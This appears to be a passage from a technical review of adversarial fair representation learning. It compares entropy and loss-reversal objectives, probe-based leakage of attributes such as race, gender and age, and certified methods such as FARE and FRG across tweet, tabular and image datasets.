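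Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used two collections of tweets to show how far apart the two scores can be. The first had 166,000 training tweets with a race label, which an earlier project had inferred from the author's location and choice of words. The second had 160,000 tweets by 436 users, whose gender and age group (18–34, or 35 and over) annotators had worked out from their profiles. The main tasks were the harmless ones of predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji and whether it had mentioned another user. Both groups and both labels were equally common, so guessing was right 50% of the time.

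The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units and acted on the encoder through gradient reversal with λ = 1. The probe had the same design as the adversary and trained on the same tweets. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%, while the probe's was 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, the probe reached 59.7%.

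The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results. The adversary finished near 50% in all four.

| Task and attribute | Probe, ordinary training | Probe, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
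| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training cut the probe's advantage over guessing by more than half in the first row, but by less than two points for gender. Overfitting does not explain the information that remained. If the encoder had removed the attribute only from the tweets it trained on, a probe limited to those tweets should have failed, but it was still right 58% to 64% of the time.

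Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. The table gives the probe's accuracy for the best setting of each kind:

| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mentions task) | Age (mentions task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, 500 to 8,000 units | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| One, λ from 0.5 to 5 | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

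These figures overstate how well the remedies work, since picking the best setting after seeing the scores favours lucky runs. No remedy worked everywhere. Training with a 5,000-unit adversary left more information about age (60.2%) than training with no adversary. At λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never rose above chance, and with ten adversaries the main task would not train. Restarting the adversary every few passes and adding layers to it did not help either. Knobbout later found that training against a linear adversary hid more than training against a neural network, which also suggests that a stronger adversary does not always hide more.

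The gender and age results come from only 436 authors, with up to 1,000 tweets each, so a probe may learn the habits of particular people rather than general signs of gender or age. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) repeated these experiments and scored the probes on new material. On held-out tweets from the same collection, by authors absent from the training data, the probes still beat chance slightly after adversarial training, at 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On two other Twitter collections, gender accuracy was 50.7% and 52.6%. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, most scores were at chance, though age on blogs reached 55.1%. Probes trained on the ordinary encoder's features transferred just as badly.

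Barrett and colleagues conclude that researchers should test probes on new samples, which seems right. But their results do not show that the features hid gender, because a vendor with labelled records from the new collection could train a fresh probe on them, which is easier than transferring an old one. The study also did not examine race, where the leakage was largest.

### Adversaries that look for different clues

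Several adversaries may all find the same clue. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, add a penalty that pushes them apart:

L_diff = λ_diff · Σ_{i≠j} ‖h_iᵀ · h_j‖²

Here h_i is the matrix of adversary i's hidden-layer outputs for a batch. The penalty is zero when the hidden-layer outputs of every pair of adversaries are orthogonal.

They used the race-labelled tweets, with training data in which 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. The test data was balanced. A fixed pretrained network, DeepMoji, turned each tweet into numbers, and two trainable layers on top produced the features. The averages over ten runs were:

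| Training | Task accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates (points) | Gap in true-negative rates (points) | Linear probe on the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% |

The penalty reduced both gaps and made the results vary less between runs, but the probe's accuracy hardly changed. Han, Baldwin and Cohn attribute the probe's result partly to DeepMoji, which stayed fixed during training. That explanation is incomplete, because the two trainable layers could have removed information about race from DeepMoji's output.

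### Reading a probe's accuracy

Chance is 50% in these experiments only because the groups are the same size. Always guessing "man" is right about 67.5% of the time on Adult and 69% on German credit. A probe with 68% accuracy on Adult has therefore learned almost nothing, but the same accuracy on balanced tweets would show a clear leak.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracies in the two groups, is a better measure than the gain over always guessing the majority group, because a probe can detect a lot about the attribute without gaining much ordinary accuracy. Always answering "man" scores a balanced accuracy of 50% whatever the group sizes. On Adult, a probe that correctly identifies 70% of the men and 70% of the women scores 70% on both measures, which is only 2.5 points above always answering "man" in ordinary accuracy but 20 points above it in balanced accuracy. Balunović,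 Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, report balanced accuracy because the groups in their datasets are so uneven.

Balanced accuracy also gives a fairness bound. If BA* is the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe, no classifier on Z can have a demographic parity gap above 2·BA* − 1. In the earlier example with a 95% majority, BA* is ½ · (97% + 40%) = 68.5%, which gives the 37-point gap. To find the best probe, training has to weight the groups equally. Computing balanced accuracy only afterwards is not enough, because a probe that learned to always guess the majority scores 50% even if Z still reveals the attribute.

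The score also depends on the probe's capacity (how complicated a pattern it can learn). In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022), Shen, Han and colleagues tried nine probes on the features of an ordinary tweet classifier. The linear probe scored 84.8%, and the eight non-linear ones scored between 87.0% and 87.9%. The difference can be much larger after debiasing. INLP (iterative null-space projection) repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes from the features the direction that probe uses. After INLP, Han, Baldwin and Cohn measured 66.6% with a linear probe, while Shen and colleagues measured 86.7% with a non-linear one, using the same kind of tweets and the same pretrained network.

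Balunović and colleagues found the same pattern on Adult. The adversary in LAFTR, with one layer of 8 units, reached 72.1% accuracy, while a probe with three layers of 200 units reached 84.6%. For Roy and Boddeti's entropy method, the training adversary had 50.0% accuracy, but a probe reached 85.2% after a simple rescaling of the features.

A probe can also score well when the encoder has removed everything it should. Shen and colleagues used online biographies labelled with one of 28 professions. By their counts, 54% of the training biographies describe men, so always guessing "man" is right 54% of the time. Guessing the more common gender in each profession (women among nurses, men among surgeons) is right 63% of the time, so features that identify the profession perfectly must allow a probe at least that accuracy. This leak matters for demographic parity but not for equalised odds, for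 which the probe should be trained and scored separately within each value of Y.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that probes for an attribute also use other features, even when they could predict the attribute perfectly without them. Suppose some features predict gender perfectly and others describe the profession. A max-margin probe, which leaves the widest possible space between the groups, still gives weight to the profession features if they help to separate the hardest cases. An encoder trained against such a probe may then destroy useful information about the profession and keep some about gender.

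In one of their examples, the encoder has to compress a profession feature and a gender feature into one number. Two possible encodings give 100% accuracy on profession and leave a linear adversary at 50% on gender. The one that mixes in some gender separates the professions more widely, so training selects it. The final classifier then depends on gender even though the adversary is at chance. The proofs assume linear layers on top of a frozen network, so they show that this failure can happen but not how common it is in deep encoders.

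### What a certificate adds

A probe that predicts S on unseen records proves that the features reveal S, but a probe that fails doesn't prove that S is gone, because its score is only a lower bound on what the best possible probe would achieve. Suppose an encoder rounds a feature to two decimal places and then writes S into the sixth decimal place. A typical neural network probe would probably miss it, but anyone who knew where to look would recover S every time. Cerrato and colleagues' automated search covers more probes than a single network does, but no finite search can cover every possible probe.

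A proof that the attribute is gone must hold for the best possible probe, and finding that probe requires the density of Z in each group. Nobody can compute this density for an ordinary neural encoder, because many inputs can lead to the same z. Provable methods restrict the encoder so that the density can be computed.

Balunović and colleagues use normalising flows, invertible networks whose effect on a probability density can be calculated exactly. One flow encodes group 0, another encodes group 1, and training brings the two densities together without an adversary. If the remaining distance between them is Δ, no probe can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + Δ)/2. On Adult this bound was 61.1%, and the strongest probe they trained reached 59.6%. Task accuracy was 84.4%, about 1.5 percentage points below the adversarial methods in the same comparison.

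The certificate, however, depends on an estimate of how the inputs are distributed in each group, and an error in that estimate adds to the bound by an amount that is often impossible to calculate. To make the estimate easier, Balunović and colleagues dropped some columns, which lowered accuracy by four points on a set of health insurance records before any fairness training began. The encoder also needs each new person's group to choose the right flow. And a bound of 61.1% still allows a parity gap of 22 points, more than the 17 or so that an ordinary classifier has on Adult, because the bound also covers classifiers built to discriminate.

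*FARE* (Fairness with Restricted Encoders; Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids estimating densities by using a decision tree as the encoder, which gives everyone in the same leaf identical features. The best probe can then only guess the group that is over-represented in each leaf, so its performance can be estimated by counting group members. For each leaf, FARE computes a confidence interval for each group's share and takes the worst case. It then averages over the leaves and converts the result into a 95%-confidence upper limit on the parity gap of any classifier trained on these features.

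The certificate depends heavily on the amount of data. If a leaf holds 50 men and 50 women, the 95% interval for the share of men runs from about 40% to 60%. If the groups are the same size and every leaf is like this one, the certificate can be no lower than about 20 points. With 10,000 people in each leaf, it could fall to about 2 points.

On the health insurance records, with age as the sensitive attribute, a classifier trained on features from one FARE encoder had 79.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 26.2 points. The certified limit on the gap was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same features, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the limit. Restricting the encoder lowered the best accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The certificates were looser when the features were used for new tasks, and in one case the certified limit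 was 73 points while the measured gap was at most 20.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, a method that lets the user set the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and a confidence level. FRG trains an encoder on 90% of the training data, then trains a separate adversary on the encoder's features. It uses the other 10% to compute an upper confidence limit on the gap in the adversary's predictions. If this limit is below ε, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and does not try another candidate on the same data, because repeated attempts would eventually let an unfair encoder pass by chance.

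With the limit ε set between 4 and 16 points on Adult and a confidence level of 90%, FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs and stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time. LAFTR and CFair often met the same limits on validation data but exceeded them on test data. FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε.

FRG's guarantee assumes its adversary is the best possible, but in practice the adversary is a trained network. The method is therefore closer to a careful probe than to FARE's counting argument. It accounts for sampling error, but a stronger classifier could still exceed the limit.

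*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) instead bounds the distance covariance between S and the learned features, which is zero only when the two are independent. As the data grows, the bound approaches the distance covariance for the ideal encoder at the chosen λ, which may be well above zero.

### Does less leakage mean fairer predictions?

In practice Z usually leaks some information about S, and many studies measure fairness by true-positive rates instead of demographic parity. Shen and colleagues tested whether lower leakage goes with smaller gaps in those rates. They trained eight kinds of model, five times each, on the tweets (with race as the sensitive attribute) and on the biographies (with gender). They measured the gap as the root mean square, over the classes, of the difference in true-positive rates between groups.

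| Method | Tweets: probe accuracy | Tweets: gap (points) | Biographies: probe accuracy | Biographies: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Diverse adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| S given to the model (Gate) | 100.0% | 9.9 | 100.0% | 9.6 |
| Resampling the groups (FairBatch) | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
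| Penalty on group losses | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Contrastive, overall | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive, within classes | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |

Shen and colleagues introduced the contrastive methods, which add a penalty that mixes the groups' features, either overall or within each class. They found that the correlation between fair features and fair predictions was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies, and concluded that one does not imply the other.

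The correlations are weak evidence. Shen and colleagues sorted the methods into five groups, fitted a bell curve to each group's results and drew 20,000 points from each curve, but these points add no information beyond the original runs. The mix of methods also affects the correlations, since Gate fully leaks the attribute by design. The results for individual methods are more convincing. On the tweets, FairBatch leaks as much as ordinary training but has a gap 29 points smaller. On the biographies, the overall contrastive method cuts the probe's accuracy by 22 points without shrinking the gap.

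One reason for the mismatch is that hiding S guarantees demographic parity but not equal true-positive rates. Suppose S and Y are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let Z equal Y in group 0 and 1 − Y in group 1. Z is then 1 for half of each group and reveals nothing about S, so no probe can beat 50% accuracy. A classifier that outputs Z satisfies demographic parity, yet its true-positive rate is 100% in group 0 and 0% in group 1. Elazar and Goldberg claim in an appendix that hiding S guarantees equalised odds when the data is balanced in this way, but this example shows that they are wrong.

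The other reason is that a classifier may not use everything its features contain. A company that will use only one model can therefore measure that model's gaps directly and largely ignore the probe.

That shortcut fails if other people will reuse the features. Luo and colleagues tuned each method on the health insurance records to predict a score of patients' other illnesses while keeping the parity gap between men and women within a limit. When new classifiers predicted age from the same features, LAFTR and two other methods exceeded the limit more often than on the original task.

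## Which objective did better in direct comparisons?

When one team trained the same network with both objectives under the same settings, neither did better. The scores that favour the entropy objective come mostly from tables that mix new results with results copied from older papers, or from probes that missed information the features must have contained.

### Roy and Boddeti's scores

In 2019 Roy and Boddeti tested their entropy objective on an artificial example, three standard datasets and two collections of photographs. The artificial data consists of points from four Gaussian clusters in the plane. Each point has a shape, which the features should reveal, and a colour, which they should hide. With λ = 0.1 for both objectives, a logistic regression probe predicted the colour correctly 63% of the time after entropy training and 70% after loss reversal. Roy and Boddeti ran both methods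 on this example, but they do not report how well either set of features predicted the shape. Without that accuracy, the probe's scores are hard to interpret, because an encoder can always hide more of S by discarding more information overall.

They give both numbers for the three standard datasets. On Adult the target is income, and on German credit it is whether a bank customer is a good credit risk. Extended Yale B contains photographs, each lit from one of five directions, of 38 people. The target is the person's identity, and the features should hide the direction of the light. Training uses 190 photographs, one for each person and direction, and testing uses the other 1,096.

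| Dataset | Entropy: target accuracy | Entropy: probe on S | Loss reversal: target accuracy | Loss reversal: probe on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 65.5% | 84.4% | 67.7% |
| German credit | 86.3% | 72.7% | 74.4% | 80.2% |
| Extended Yale B | 89% | 40% | 89% | 57% |

The entropy objective looks at least as good throughout the table, but Roy and Boddeti did not rerun the loss-reversal method. They present the rival scores on Yale B as baselines from earlier papers. On the other two datasets, the loss-reversal target accuracies match those Xie and colleagues published in 2017 to the last digit, so they are almost certainly copied too. Xie and colleagues gave their encoder S as an extra input, fixed λ at 1 for Adult and German credit, and used logistic regression as the probe, while Roy and Boddeti gave the encoder only X and trained a new adversary as the probe. Any of these differences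 could move a score by a point or two.

On Adult, the two methods differ by only a point or two. Always answering "man" is right about 67.4% of the time. The loss-reversal probe beat that rule by 0.3 points, and the entropy probe fell 1.9 points short of it. A probe that does worse than a constant answer has learned badly, so its score is weak evidence of how much the features reveal about sex. As the last section described, Balunović and colleagues later reached 85.2% on features from the entropy method after rescaling them. The two methods' target accuracies differ by 0.2 points, less than the 0.3 points of sampling error expected from a test set of about 15,000 people.

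### Conflicting scores on German credit

The German credit result is the most striking in the table and the least believable. Its target accuracy of 86.3% is about 11 points above the 75.4% that ordinary training reached in Han and colleagues' 2023 benchmark. It also conflicts with a second paper from the same laboratory. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) reports 72.5% target accuracy and 80.0% probe accuracy for the same entropy method, slightly behind loss reversal on the target and level with it on leakage. Klein and Nabi's 2025 comparison repeats these later figures, rounded to 0.72 and 0.80.

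One possible explanation is that two columns were swapped. Roy and Boddeti report that a model trained on the raw inputs, with no attempt to hide the sensitive attribute, scores 87% on the target and 80% on that attribute. Sadeghi and colleagues report the same two numbers the other way round. If the entropy method's scores were also swapped, its true target accuracy would be 72.7%, close to the 72.5% in the later paper, and the probe would have reached 86.3%, nearly its score on the raw inputs. But the later paper puts the probe at 80.0%, so a swap cannot explain everything.

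The papers also differ on which attribute the features should hide. Xie and colleagues name gender for German credit and age for Adult, Roy and Boddeti name gender for both, and Sadeghi and colleagues name age for German credit and gender for Adult. The German credit scores fit the last version. Always guessing the more common gender on that dataset is right 69% of the time, and always guessing the more common age group is right 81% of the time. The older methods' probes all scored between 79.5% and 80.5%, so they did no better than guessing if the attribute was age, which matches what Xie and colleagues report, but beat guessing by more than ten points if it was gender.

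Whether a paper hid gender or age matters for every later table that includes the German credit dataset. Sarhan and colleagues, who hid gender, reported a probe accuracy of 71% in 2020 and compared it with older scores of about 80%. Klein and Nabi also hid gender, and their table shows 70% for their own method, 71% for that of Sarhan and colleagues and 79% to 81% for all the others. All of these methods are probably at the guessing rate, which differs between gender and age, so the ten-point gap is not good evidence that the newer methods leak less. The 72.7% that Roy and Boddeti report may also be for gender, while the scores they copied may be for age. German credit therefore gives no usable evidence about either objective.

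### Hiding the light on Yale B

The 17-point gap on Extended Yale B is harder to dismiss. The direction of the light is unrelated to who is in the picture, so an encoder can hide it without losing accuracy, and a probe guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. Both methods improved on a logistic regression on the raw pixels, which identified 78% of the people and 96% of the light directions, but their features still contained a good deal of information about the light.

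The comparison still reflects the two teams' training settings as much as their objectives. Roy and Boddeti used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.05, while Xie and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and mention no weight decay. In the simple games two sections ago, weight decay was enough to make loss reversal converge.

Another implementation of entropy training suggests how much such details matter. On Yale B, with only five groups, Klein and Nabi's focal objective is the same as the ordinary entropy objective. It gave 90% on identity and 20% for the probe, which is chance. The probe result for Roy and Boddeti's implementation was 40%, so two implementations of one objective differ by 20 points, more than the 17 points between the objectives in the 2019 table. The encoders also differ, since Klein and Nabi's splits the features into two halves. Klein and Nabi's table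 also contains a copying error. It lists Roy and Boddeti's method at 0.89 on identity and 0.57 for the probe, which repeats the loss-reversal row, although both 2019 papers give 40% for the probe.

An approach without any adversarial training shows that chance was within reach in 2019. Sadeghi and colleagues replaced the classifier and the adversary with linear regressions, whose best responses have an exact formula. Let J_Y and J_S be the smallest mean squared errors that a linear regression on Z can achieve for Y and for S. The encoder then solves

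min (encoder) (1 − λ) · J_Y − λ · J_S

The problem is neither convex nor differentiable, but it reduces to finding the eigenvectors of one matrix. Each eigenvector is a direction in the data, and its eigenvalue is λ times what the direction contributes to predicting S, minus (1 − λ) times what it contributes to predicting Y. The encoder keeps only the directions with negative eigenvalues, whose weighted contribution to predicting Y is larger than their weighted contribution to predicting S. Training is not iterative, so it cannot oscillate. A version that first maps the inputs through a kernel scored 86% on identity, three points lower than either adversarial method, but a probe predicted the lighting correctly only 20% of the time, no better than chance.

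### The CIFAR frontiers

Roy and Boddeti ran both objectives themselves on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same encoder (ResNet-18, a standard image network). On CIFAR-10, the target is whether a picture shows something living, such as a dog, or non-living, such as a truck, and S is which of the ten classes the picture belongs to. On CIFAR-100, the target is one of the 20 superclasses and S is again the class. They varied λ and, from five repeats, kept only the results that no other result beat. They conclude that the entropy objective gives the better frontier on CIFAR-10 and a far better one on CIFAR-100.

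They describe the ideal outcome as perfect accuracy on the target with the probe at random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. No features can achieve both, because the target narrows down the class. On CIFAR-10, the target is whether the picture shows a living thing, which is true of 60% of the pictures. A probe given the target can guess among the six living classes or the four non-living ones, and is right 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 20% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the target is the superclass, and guessing one of its five classes also succeeds 20% of the time.

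The same reasoning works when the target classifier makes mistakes. A probe can run the target classifier on Z and name a class that fits its answer. On CIFAR-100 this probe is right one fifth as often as the classifier. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy is (a + b)/10, where a and b are the shares of living and non-living pictures that the classifier gets right. For a given overall accuracy, a + b is smallest when all the errors are on non-living pictures. On both datasets, the target accuracy therefore sets a minimum for the accuracy of the best possible probe. The table compares that minimum with some of the probe accuracies that Roy and Boddeti measured.

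| Dataset and objective | Target accuracy | Measured probe | Floor for the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, loss reversal | 97.5% | 20.8% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, loss reversal | 91.2% | 14.3% | 17.8% |
| CIFAR-10, entropy | 96.8% | 21.1% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10, entropy | 95.0% | 19.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, entropy | 92.3% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100, loss reversal | 70.5% | 15.1% | 14.1% |
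| CIFAR-100, loss reversal | 69.4% | 14.4% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-100, loss reversal | 24.7% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, entropy | 70.5% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100, entropy | 67.6% | 13.2% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-100, entropy | 63.8% | 8.4% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100, entropy | 62.0% | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100, entropy | 59.1% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

The entropy objective's advantage comes from points that fall below the floor. At 59.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the measured probe classified 2.8% of the classes correctly, while a probe built from only the target classifier would have reached 11.8%, so the features contained information that the measured probe missed. One of the loss-reversal points on CIFAR-10 has the same problem. Roy and Boddeti summarise each frontier by the area above it, which heavily rewards such points.

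The reported entropy of the probe's predictions suggests the same fault. On CIFAR-10, the entropy method reached 2.26 nats with a target accuracy of 96.8%, close to the 2.30 nats of a uniform prediction over ten classes. Features that identify living things 96.8% of the time reduce the uncertainty about the class by at least 0.53 nats, so a calibrated probe would have averaged at most about 1.77 nats, and this one was far underconfident. A plausible reason is that entropy training shrinks the features, as in the one-weight example earlier, and weight decay makes it hard for a new probe to learn the large weights it needs to read them. Rescaling the features before probing would have tested this.

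Excluding the impossible points, loss reversal is slightly ahead where target accuracy is high. On CIFAR-100, at 70.5% target accuracy, the probe scored 15.1% after loss reversal and 16.4% after entropy training. On CIFAR-10, the probe scored slightly lower after loss reversal at 97.5% target accuracy than after entropy training at 96.8%. These differences are small and come from hand-picked best runs, and all the scores are within about two points of the floor. Even after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the probe reached only 23.4%, so there was little to remove beyond what the target itself reveals. In 2020 Sarhan and colleagues reported 97.3% target accuracy with a probe score of 19.1% on CIFAR-10, and 70.7% with 14.5% on CIFAR-100. These results are at the floor to within sampling error, so no later method can do noticeably better at the same target accuracy.

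### Two objectives under one protocol

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) set up a cleaner test in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*. Their dataset, CIFAR-10S, takes the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and turns some of them grey. In five of the ten classes, 5% of the pictures become grey, and in the other five, 95% do. Half of all the training pictures are in colour, but colour predicts the class. The task is to name the class, and S is whether the picture is in colour.

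The test set contains every picture twice, once in colour and once in grey, so whether a picture is in colour gives no clue to its class. A model that has learned to rely on colour loses accuracy, so plain test accuracy measures the bias. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10S scored 89.0% on the colour test pictures, while one trained only on grey pictures scored 93.0% on the same pictures.

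The comparison included two adversarial methods. One used the uniform confusion loss of Alvi and colleagues, with the adversary on the features just before the classifier. The other used loss reversal with the gradient projection of Zhang and colleagues, with the adversary on the classifier's output. Other combinations of loss and layer gave similar results. Uniform confusion serves here as a proxy for the closely related entropy objective.

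Mazumder, Singh and Namboodiri (2021), in *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation*, reran both methods with the same training settings on 5% of the data, or 250 pictures per class. Both teams also replaced the grey pictures with other variants, which were either small ImageNet pictures of the same classes or CIFAR pictures that were cropped, or blurred by shrinking and then enlarging them. The table shows the average accuracy over the two kinds of test picture.

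| Data | Ordinary training | Uniform confusion | Loss reversal with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and grey, all data | 88.5 ± 0.3 | 83.8 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 1.0 |
| CIFAR and ImageNet, all data | 79.4 ± 0.4 | 74.1 ± 0.6 | 73.1 ± 3.0 |
| Colour and grey, 5% | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 42.6 ± 1.4 | 42.6 ± 1.4 |
| CIFAR and ImageNet, 5% | 42.2 ± 0.5 | 44.8 ± 1.2 | 44.0 ± 1.3 |
| Full and cropped, 5% | 42.2 ± 0.6 | 44.3 ± 1.2 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
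| Sharp and blurred to 16 × 16, 5% | 40.7 ± 0.7 | 41.2 ± 1.1 | 41.4 ± 1.4 |
| Sharp and blurred to 8 × 8, 5% | 34.4 ± 0.7 | 34.1 ± 1.4 | 33.3 ± 1.3 |

The two objectives are never more than a point apart, and in every row the gap is smaller than the uncertainty. Uniform confusion is ahead in three rows, loss reversal is ahead in three, and they tie in one. Averaged over all seven rows, uniform confusion leads by 0.2 points. Such similar results would be expected because the two objectives have nearly the same optimum.

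The table gives only weak support for the claim that a uniform target makes training steadier. For the full data, its ± figures are two standard deviations over five runs. Loss reversal varied five times as much as uniform confusion on the CIFAR and ImageNet mixture, which fits Roy and Boddeti's prediction, but the two varied about equally in the other six rows.

Neither method beat ordinary training by much, and with all the data both did worse than it by four to six points. Wang and colleagues also report a bias score for the full colour and grey data. For each class it takes the pictures that the model assigned to that class, finds the share that come from the commoner of the two kinds, and subtracts one half, so a model that ignores colour scores close to zero. Ordinary training scored 0.074, loss reversal 0.094 and uniform confusion 0.101. The adversaries did hide colour to some extent,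 since a linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 78.2%. Yet the predictions depended on colour more than before. (The text of the paper gives the accuracy of uniform confusion as 83.4%, while its table has 83.8%. Nothing turns on the difference.)

Wang and colleagues tested only one of the two objectives, uniform confusion, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "bald". The models had to recognise 39 attributes, and on average 80% of an attribute's positive examples come from one gender. The study scored the models by mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with an attribute above those without it, and weighted the test pictures so that men and women counted equally. Ordinary training scored 74.7, while uniform confusion scored 71.9 even after an extensive search over its settings. In 2021, Mazumder and colleagues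 found a wider gap with 5% of the training data, 65.3 for ordinary training against 56.8 for uniform confusion.

### Why both objectives lost accuracy

Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy fell because adversarial training made the features less informative about class as well as colour. In their plots of the features, colour and grey pictures mix after adversarial training, but so do neighbouring classes. To support this explanation, they trained a classifier only on colour pictures, so that it had no reason to learn the difference between colour and grey. They then froze it and trained a linear probe on its features to tell colour pictures from grey ones. The probe was right 82% of the time. They argue that if features that are good for recognising objects separate the two kinds of picture anyway, forbidding the separation must damage the features.

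The experiment makes this plausible without proving it, because a network might be able to lose that separation without much harm. A simpler reason for the damage is that, by design, the class almost determines whether a training picture is in colour. If an encoder revealed only the class, the best adversary would still predict colour correctly 95% of the time, and I(S;Z) would be 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. Both objectives penalise those 0.71 bits, so both push the encoder to remove class information. In Wang and colleagues' versions of the two losses, neither adversary receives Y. An adversary that did would not penalise the encoder for revealing the class, as in Reimers and colleagues' example of the dogs with dark fur. A fair test of adversarial training on CIFAR-10S would have included this version.

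The method that did best had no adversary. Wang and colleagues call it domain-independent training. One network produces the features, and two separate classifiers sit on top of it, one for colour pictures and one for grey. In training, each picture updates only the classifier for its own kind, along with the shared network. At test time the model ignores which kind of picture it has been given and adds up the two classifiers' scores for each class:

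ŷ = argmax over y of [score(y, colour classifier) + score(y, grey classifier)]

The colour classifier was trained on many examples of five classes and few of the other five, so it favours the first five. The grey classifier has the opposite bias. Adding their scores probably works because the two biases roughly cancel. Using only the classifier that matches the test picture gave 88.9%, hardly better than ordinary training, while adding the scores gave 92.0 ± 0.1%, with a bias score of 0.004. Adding the scores was also the best of the methods on the CIFAR and ImageNet mixture (83.5%). On CelebA it beat ordinary training (76.3), but simple oversampling of the rarer combinations did better (77.6). With 5% of the data, adding the scores reached 58.8% on the colour and grey pictures, 16 points more than either adversarial method.

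Domain-independent training needs S in training but not afterwards, like most of the adversarial methods. It isn't designed to hide S in the features, so it doesn't help someone who wants to share Z with a vendor. Its advantage also shrinks as the correlation weakens. On CelebA, results always improved for attributes with more than 80% of their positive examples in one gender. Results for attributes with a weaker skew sometimes got worse, because each classifier had fewer examples to learn from.

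### Many groups and focal entropy

All the comparisons that tested both objectives under the same protocol hide an attribute with two values. The objectives could perform differently with many groups, where the uniform target can conflict with the task. The CIFAR-100 frontiers give a hint of this. At 70.5% target accuracy, loss reversal was one point above the floor and entropy maximisation was more than two points above it. Loss reversal does not pull the adversary towards a fixed prediction, so it does not conflict with features that reveal the superclass.

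Klein and Nabi designed focal entropy for this situation in 2025, and they compare it with plain entropy in their own network:

| Data | Objective | Target accuracy | Probe on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Plain entropy | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Focal entropy | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, 10,177 identities | Plain entropy | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| CelebA, 10,177 identities | Focal entropy | 0.90 | below 0.01 |

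On CIFAR-100, focal entropy was 12 points more accurate than plain entropy at equal leakage, and it looks better still when leakage is compared with the lowest level possible. Each superclass contains five classes, so features that predict the superclass 82% of the time must let some probe identify the class 16.4% of the time. Focal entropy leaked no more than this, so the probe found nothing beyond the superclass. Plain entropy leaked two points more than its minimum of 14%. Its results agree well with the 70.5% accuracy and 16.4% leakage that Roy and Boddeti obtained for plain entropy in 2019 with a different network.

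On CelebA, the task was to predict the labelled attributes while hiding the person's identity. Without an adversary, a probe identified the person in 75.1% of the pictures. Plain entropy cut this to 6.1%, and focal entropy cut it to 0.7% with no loss of target accuracy. A probe with about twice the capacity reached 0.9%. Random guessing is right less than 0.1% of the time, so some identity information remained.

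These are single scores with no measure of spread, and plain entropy oscillated during training in Klein and Nabi's experiments, so its score may depend on when they stopped. They also give no accuracy for their CIFAR-100 network with the adversary switched off. Roy and Boddeti's ordinary network reached 72%, ten points below focal entropy, which suggests that Klein and Nabi's network is simply stronger. The comparison with plain entropy is still informative because it uses the same network, but the comparisons with other papers' methods are nearly worthless.

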